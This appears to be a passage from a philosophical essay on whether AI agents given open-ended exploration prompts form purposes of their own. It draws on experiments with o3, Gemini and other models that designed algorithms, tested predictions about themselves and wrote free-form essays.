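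In one run, o3 began by reviewing what it knew about ant colonies. It then designed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by working through the code. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its notes instead, counted the prediction as wrong and designed a better experiment.

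These agents had tasks in the full sense, because they set standards and recognised when they had not met them. It is less clear that they started without one. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said it was there to investigate freely. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training data, and the differences between models given the same prompt support this view.

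Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. When they asked 20 models to write about anything, another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models differed more when they could browse the web and run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also did more in each session. But here too the models were told in the prompt that they had free time, so the experiment does not show whether they would start anything without an invitation.

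A defender of given tasks can therefore treat exploration as the assignment and the ants as one way to carry it out. The o3 run looks more like the beginning of a purpose on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, since the idea of marking bad routes came from the agent's earlier work and then guided what it did next. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had returned to the ants after being given another job, but each run lasted only ten cycles and nobody tried this. On the constitutive account, the project was never the agent's own, because the run ended before o3 had fixed the program's four bugs and the agent was no less able to go on existing.
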